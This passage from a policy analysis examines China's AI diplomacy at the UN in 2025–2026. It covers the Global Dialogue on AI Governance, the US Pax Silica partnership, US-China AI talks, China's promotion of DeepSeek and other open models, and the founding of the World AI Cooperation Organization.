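CSIS describes a "leadership vacuum that China appears ready to fill". Basu agrees that the American retreat gives China an opening, and adds that cuts at the State Department have weakened the diplomats and civil-society groups who used to contest Chinese positions. But he finds that developing countries have not explicitly endorsed China's programme, even when they use Chinese AI products or attend Chinese seminars.

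So far other countries have taken the visible roles. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Dialogue, and neither of the Panel's co-chairs is Chinese. China's best opening is probably to influence the agenda, because its signature issue, capacity-building, is also a priority for governments. Tanner and colleagues report that the consultations before Geneva drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first.

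China also stands to gain little from the US rejection. Before the August adoption, the UN Secretariat estimated the resolution's initial costs at $12,800 for 2025 and $60,000 to $100,000 a year after that, excluding travel and the meetings themselves. More importantly, the UN has no control over the companies that build the most powerful systems. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the Panel's report, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. Agreements reached at the UN without the United States will have little effect on most of that capacity.

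American companies have also stayed involved in the UN's work on AI, even as their government has pulled back. At the launch of the Dialogue, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for closing capacity gaps, while Meta urged other countries to follow the Action Plan. Smith also sits on a commission that the ITU launched in July 2026, alongside heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. The companies have their own interests, and they cannot vote or negotiate a resolution. But governments looking for investment or training can meet them at UN events whether or not the State Department sends anyone.

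The American absence could matter more in 2027, when governments are due to negotiate the common understandings. If US diplomats stay away, China will face less resistance to its language on a "non-discriminatory environment". The EU and others might resist, but they have less reason to defend American export controls.

### Pax Silica as a rival route

The United States has meanwhile been building its own partnership, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths among friendly countries. Its founding declaration is non-binding. Ten more partners joined at a second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. The US and 34 other countries also signed a statement there in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI.

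The new partners included the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Costa Rica and El Salvador. Costa Rica had co-facilitated the UN negotiations, and El Salvador was due to co-chair the Geneva Dialogue less than two weeks later. Governments apparently see no contradiction in joining the partnership while taking part in the UN process. This counts against the idea that every country Washington annoys at the UN moves closer to China.

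Pax Silica has money and access to technology to offer, which the UN bodies lack, but not yet much of either. The State Department has offered three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports. Experts at a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize noted that the initiative had no public framework or roadmap. They also said that many signatories wanted reassurance about access to the best American models, after the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Such interruptions weaken the partnership because it offers members reliable access to American technology.

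### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The US has been more willing to discuss AI with China directly. After a summit in September 2026, it announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) notes in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written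 statement after the talks included this agreement.

These talks only partly bypass the UN. Military AI lies outside the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue, and two governments can handle a sudden incident more easily than a yearly meeting of 193 countries can. But the talks are somewhat inconsistent with China's claim that the UN should be the main channel, since Beijing has been content to discuss the most sensitive questions with Washington alone. China probably has a place in these talks more because of its technical strength than because of anything it has done at the UN.

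US-China talks could even help the UN process. The experts at the July discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the two countries first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when an open-weight model causes an incident.

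## How has China used DeepSeek and open models at the UN, and how have other countries responded?

Chinese officials seem to have rarely mentioned DeepSeek at the UN. Ambassador Fu Cong discussed the company in February 2025 because a reporter asked about it. In later speeches, he and his colleagues talked about capacity-building and, by 2026, about open-source AI in general. Other countries use Chinese models, and 37 have joined China as founding members of WAICO, the AI organization it proposed in 2025. None appears to have cited DeepSeek as a reason for joining.

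DeepSeek could still have increased China's influence by giving it an argument against US export controls, giving it something useful to offer developing countries, and making its other promises more credible.

### An argument against export controls

Fu spoke about DeepSeek at a press conference in New York on 3 February 2025, two weeks after R1's release. China had just taken over the presidency of the Security Council, and he also answered questions on tariffs, fentanyl and the Panama Canal. According to UNifeed's *UN / CHINA UNITED STATES* (2025), he said that "technological containment and technological restriction do not work" and that the US in particular should learn this lesson. *From Huawei, Tiktok, to Deepseek* (2025), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, adds that he asked how many more companies the US wanted to ban after Huawei, TikTok and DeepSeek. He then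 called on the two countries to cooperate so that developing countries could benefit equally from AI.

Fu had objected to American restrictions before, including on the day the General Assembly adopted China's 2024 resolution. R1 gave him a much better example, because he could now say that the restrictions were ineffective as well as unfair.

R1 is weaker evidence of failure than Fu suggested, because nobody knows how much better DeepSeek would have done with unlimited chips. China has about a fifth as much computing power as the US in the largest AI supercomputers. Chinese companies had also been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, the US has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule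 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot, a Chinese rival of DeepSeek, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips in overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If so, restrictions can slow Chinese developers considerably, even though they haven't stopped them.

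### Open models as an offer

Chinese diplomats were slow to offer R1 to other countries. In early May 2025, three months after the press conference, Fu opened a meeting of the Group of Friends that China co-chairs with Zambia. His speech, *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (Fu, 2025), lists China's 2023 initiative, its 2024 resolution and two seminars in Beijing and Shanghai with over 180 participants, but mentions neither DeepSeek nor open source. If R1 had changed China's message at the UN right away, this speech to developing countries would probably have shown it.

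The message had changed by the time the same group met in New York on 5 May 2026. Chen Jiachang, China's vice-minister of science and technology, told the meeting that China was pursuing an open-source approach to AI, according to China Daily's *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI* (2026). He said that China's open-source communities had developed more than 170,000 multimodal models (models that handle more than one kind of data, such as text and images) and supported over 20 million developers worldwide. On 31 July, Fu listed "open-source cooperation" among the principles that would guide China's consultations at the UN, China Daily (2026) reported.

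Chinese officials made their clearest pitch in Geneva in July 2026, at AI for Good, a UN summit held in the same week as the first Dialogue. According to Semafor's *China pitches the world on open-source AI* (2026), the implicit message was that the most advanced American models can be restrictive and expensive, while open models can help lower-income countries develop. At a panel hosted by the Chinese government, Yu Xiaohui, president of a government think tank, said that open source was "good for all countries and all groups and all people". Officials from Russia, Pakistan, Zambia and the Maldives also spoke. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that China also presented its cheap open models as a public good at the Dialogue itself.

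The offer is attractive because a ministry or university can run an open-weight model on its own computers, adapt it to a local language and keep using it if the developer or a foreign government later changes its policy. But it needs the computers, electricity and staff to do so. At the May 2026 meeting, Zambia's UN ambassador, Chola Milambo, warned that gaps in computing power, data and financing could widen the divide between rich and poor countries. Access to free models does little to close those gaps. Milambo also described capacity-building as a partnership rather than a transfer.

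### What China can credibly promise

Chinese companies build nearly the best models, so China can promise other countries more than training courses. China Daily's report on the May meeting quotes a Stanford University study from April 2026, which found that leading Chinese and American systems had "effectively closed the performance gap". As of late 2026, the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. That delay may not matter much to a government that wants a model it can download and control.

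DeepSeek accounts for a smaller share of China's credibility than it did in early 2025. It is still releasing models, including V4-Flash, which entered public testing in July 2026, but it now has strong Chinese competitors. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. China's credibility is more secure because it no longer depends on one company, but DeepSeek's own contribution is harder to isolate.

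So far, the Chinese government has mostly continued to promise training. It offered 200 programmes in September 2025, and on 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping added 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. That is 1,000 places a year, or fewer than eight for each member of the Group of 77. The Group of Friends works on a similar scale. Fu said in May 2026 that its meetings and workshops had brought together nearly 200 representatives of member states in two years. That is only slightly more than the 180 participants he had counted a year earlier, although the two figures may cover different groups of people.

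China appears to be broadening its offer. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, its economic planning agency published an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing and open ecosystems, as Tanner and colleagues report. However, the plan would need to come with money or machines to address the shortages Milambo described.

Chinese diplomats also depend on companies whose interests may differ from theirs. Experts at the Brookings discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize noticed that commercial pressure was moving companies towards "a more hybrid openness posture", in which they release models in stages. If Chinese companies start keeping their best models closed, as the leading American ones do, the government will have less to offer.

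### China at the first Dialogue

The first Dialogue, on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. These figures come from the co-chairs' summary, as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, spoke in the session on AI divides. According to *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he asked governments to uphold the UN as the "main channel" and to focus on capacity-building. He also said that countries had the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". DeepSeek and open source don't appear in the ministry's account of the speech, but Chinese models matter most to this last point, because the US wants other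 countries to build on American systems and the right to refuse means little without a good alternative.

Li Lecheng, then China's minister of industry and information technology, also attended and said China was willing to help build a global governance system, according to 中国电子报's *李乐成出席联合国首届人工智能治理全球对话* (2026). Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that China's legislature removed him as minister on 6 November.

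Jia had chosen the subject that governments ranked first in the consultations before Geneva. In their summary, the co-chairs found agreement that developing countries needed sustained investment, more cooperation and access to technology. But they also stressed building "capacity, not access alone", according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an abstract from the UN's digital technology office (ODET). This supports China's long-standing theme but also shows the limits of free models, which mainly provide access.

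China got less of what it wanted on the UN's role. The co-chairs called the organization "a distinctive convening platform", a much weaker role than the main channel for AI governance. They also gave prominence to human rights and the protection of children, and said companies and civil society need to be involved. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, asked for commitments backed by financing and measurable progress in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026). That demand falls mainly on rich countries, but China may find it increasingly hard to meet by offering seminars.

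### Who uses Chinese models, and who bans them?

Nobody can fully count the users of open-weight models, because people can run copies without telling the developer. Chen's figure of 20 million developers comes from a government that is promoting the models, and it does not show how many of them are in developing countries or use DeepSeek. Companies that host models can measure the traffic on their own services, but they miss private copies and have a commercial interest in the results.

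Less exact evidence suggests real demand. Participants in the Brookings discussion said several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were harder to get or afford, or were mixing the two. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (Chatham House, 2026) describes a difficult choice for governments between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. Some would rather not choose. In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House writes that shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports could achieve this, making it easier for a country to work with several sets of rules.

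Some government bodies restricted DeepSeek almost immediately. In late January 2025, NASA blocked access to it and barred employees from using it, citing national security and privacy, and the US Navy told its members to avoid it, according to CNBC reports cited by Global Times. Global Times also reports, citing the South China Morning Post, that Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon rushed to adopt R1.

Privacy concerns are strongest when people use DeepSeek's own service, which receives whatever they type. People who run the model on their own computers can keep that data there. But Basu warns that a model made by a Chinese company might automatically censor content on subjects such as the right to protest, wherever it is run. Governments worried about this have reason to be cautious even if the model is free.

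### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the best test of whether governments will commit to a Chinese proposal. Premier Li Qiang announced it in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). He also presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan, a 13-point programme covering safety, infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development. The plan describes the UN as the "main channel" for AI governance and refers to the Global Digital Compact. Li presented it three days after the US released its AI Action Plan, but the timing may be a coincidence because he was speaking at an annual conference.

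Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). But WAICO is outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). China is therefore asking governments to treat the UN as the main channel while building a separate body headquartered in Shanghai.

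Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence made the project look more compatible with the UN, which probably helped China with governments that did not want to undermine the Dialogue.

Participants in the Brookings discussion a week later described WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and said it had no Western and few African participants. The list of signatories does not seem to support the remark about Africa. TNW counts 10 African countries among the first 29 signatories, or about a third, which is slightly more than Africa's share of UN members. Three more African countries (Togo, Sudan and Tanzania) signed at the end of July, along with Brunei,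 Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Dominica, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

By 9 November, WAICO had 38 founding members, a fifth of the UN's membership. China had become the first to ratify the agreement three days earlier, and its foreign ministry was still speaking of getting the organization running, as 曹 and 孙 report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). Far fewer countries signed the agreement than the 140 or so that sponsored China's 2024 resolution. But signing a treaty is a more serious step than sponsoring a non-binding text, so the 38 signatures are better evidence of support.

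Kazakhstan joined the American-led Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, so signing is not evidence of exclusive loyalty to China. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, then praised China's leadership in setting up WAICO. Kazakhstan evidently wants access to both countries' technology. Basu expects China to use WAICO to build agreement among members before UN negotiations. This could work on capacity-building, where members already largely agree, but it would be harder on questions that forced members like Kazakhstan to oppose the United States.

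### Do users of Chinese models support China's agenda?

One view in the Brookings discussion was that China has done more for capacity-building by releasing open models than through its diplomatic commitments. This is plausible, given how few training places China has offered, but the discussion was anonymous and the summary gives no figures. Even if the view is right, it doesn't show that the models have won China support at the UN. DeepSeek released R1 to everyone, including people in countries that vote against China, and downloading it doesn't oblige a government to support China.

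Basu sees a gap between using Chinese products and endorsing China's programme, and he adds that many developing countries also value human rights safeguards. The claim in his May 2026 essay that these countries had not backed China's proposed institutions needs revising now that 37 other governments have signed up to WAICO. His broader argument holds up better, because governments can join an organization for its training and contacts without accepting China's views on state control of technology.

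CSIS found in 2025 that China's position at the UN was broadly consistent with its earlier statements at the Bletchley AI summit in Britain in 2023, in the General Assembly's work on capacity-building, and at the Paris summit in February 2025. Fu's May 2025 speech and the 2024 resolution, which already mentioned the benefits of open models, both fit this account well. The more frequent references to open source in 2026 are a change of emphasis. R1 may have contributed to this change, but the references came more than a year after its release, when several Chinese companies had strong open models to promote.

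DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, gives the models a larger role in *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road*, arguing that open-source AI makes China's whole technology package more attractive. Chinese firms increasingly sell telecom networks, data centres and applications together, and a country that buys one part has reason to buy the others, which makes switching expensive. DFRLab sees alignment with China in AI governance among partners such as Saudi Arabia, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam and Cuba, but also growing worries about surveillance, debt and dependence.

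If DFRLab is right, China's influence comes less from the models than from the infrastructure around them. A government can replace a downloaded model fairly easily, but not a national network or a data centre built on Chinese credit. China had also been exporting networks and surveillance systems for years before DeepSeek released R1, so a partner's support at the UN may reflect those older ties even if its ministries now use DeepSeek.
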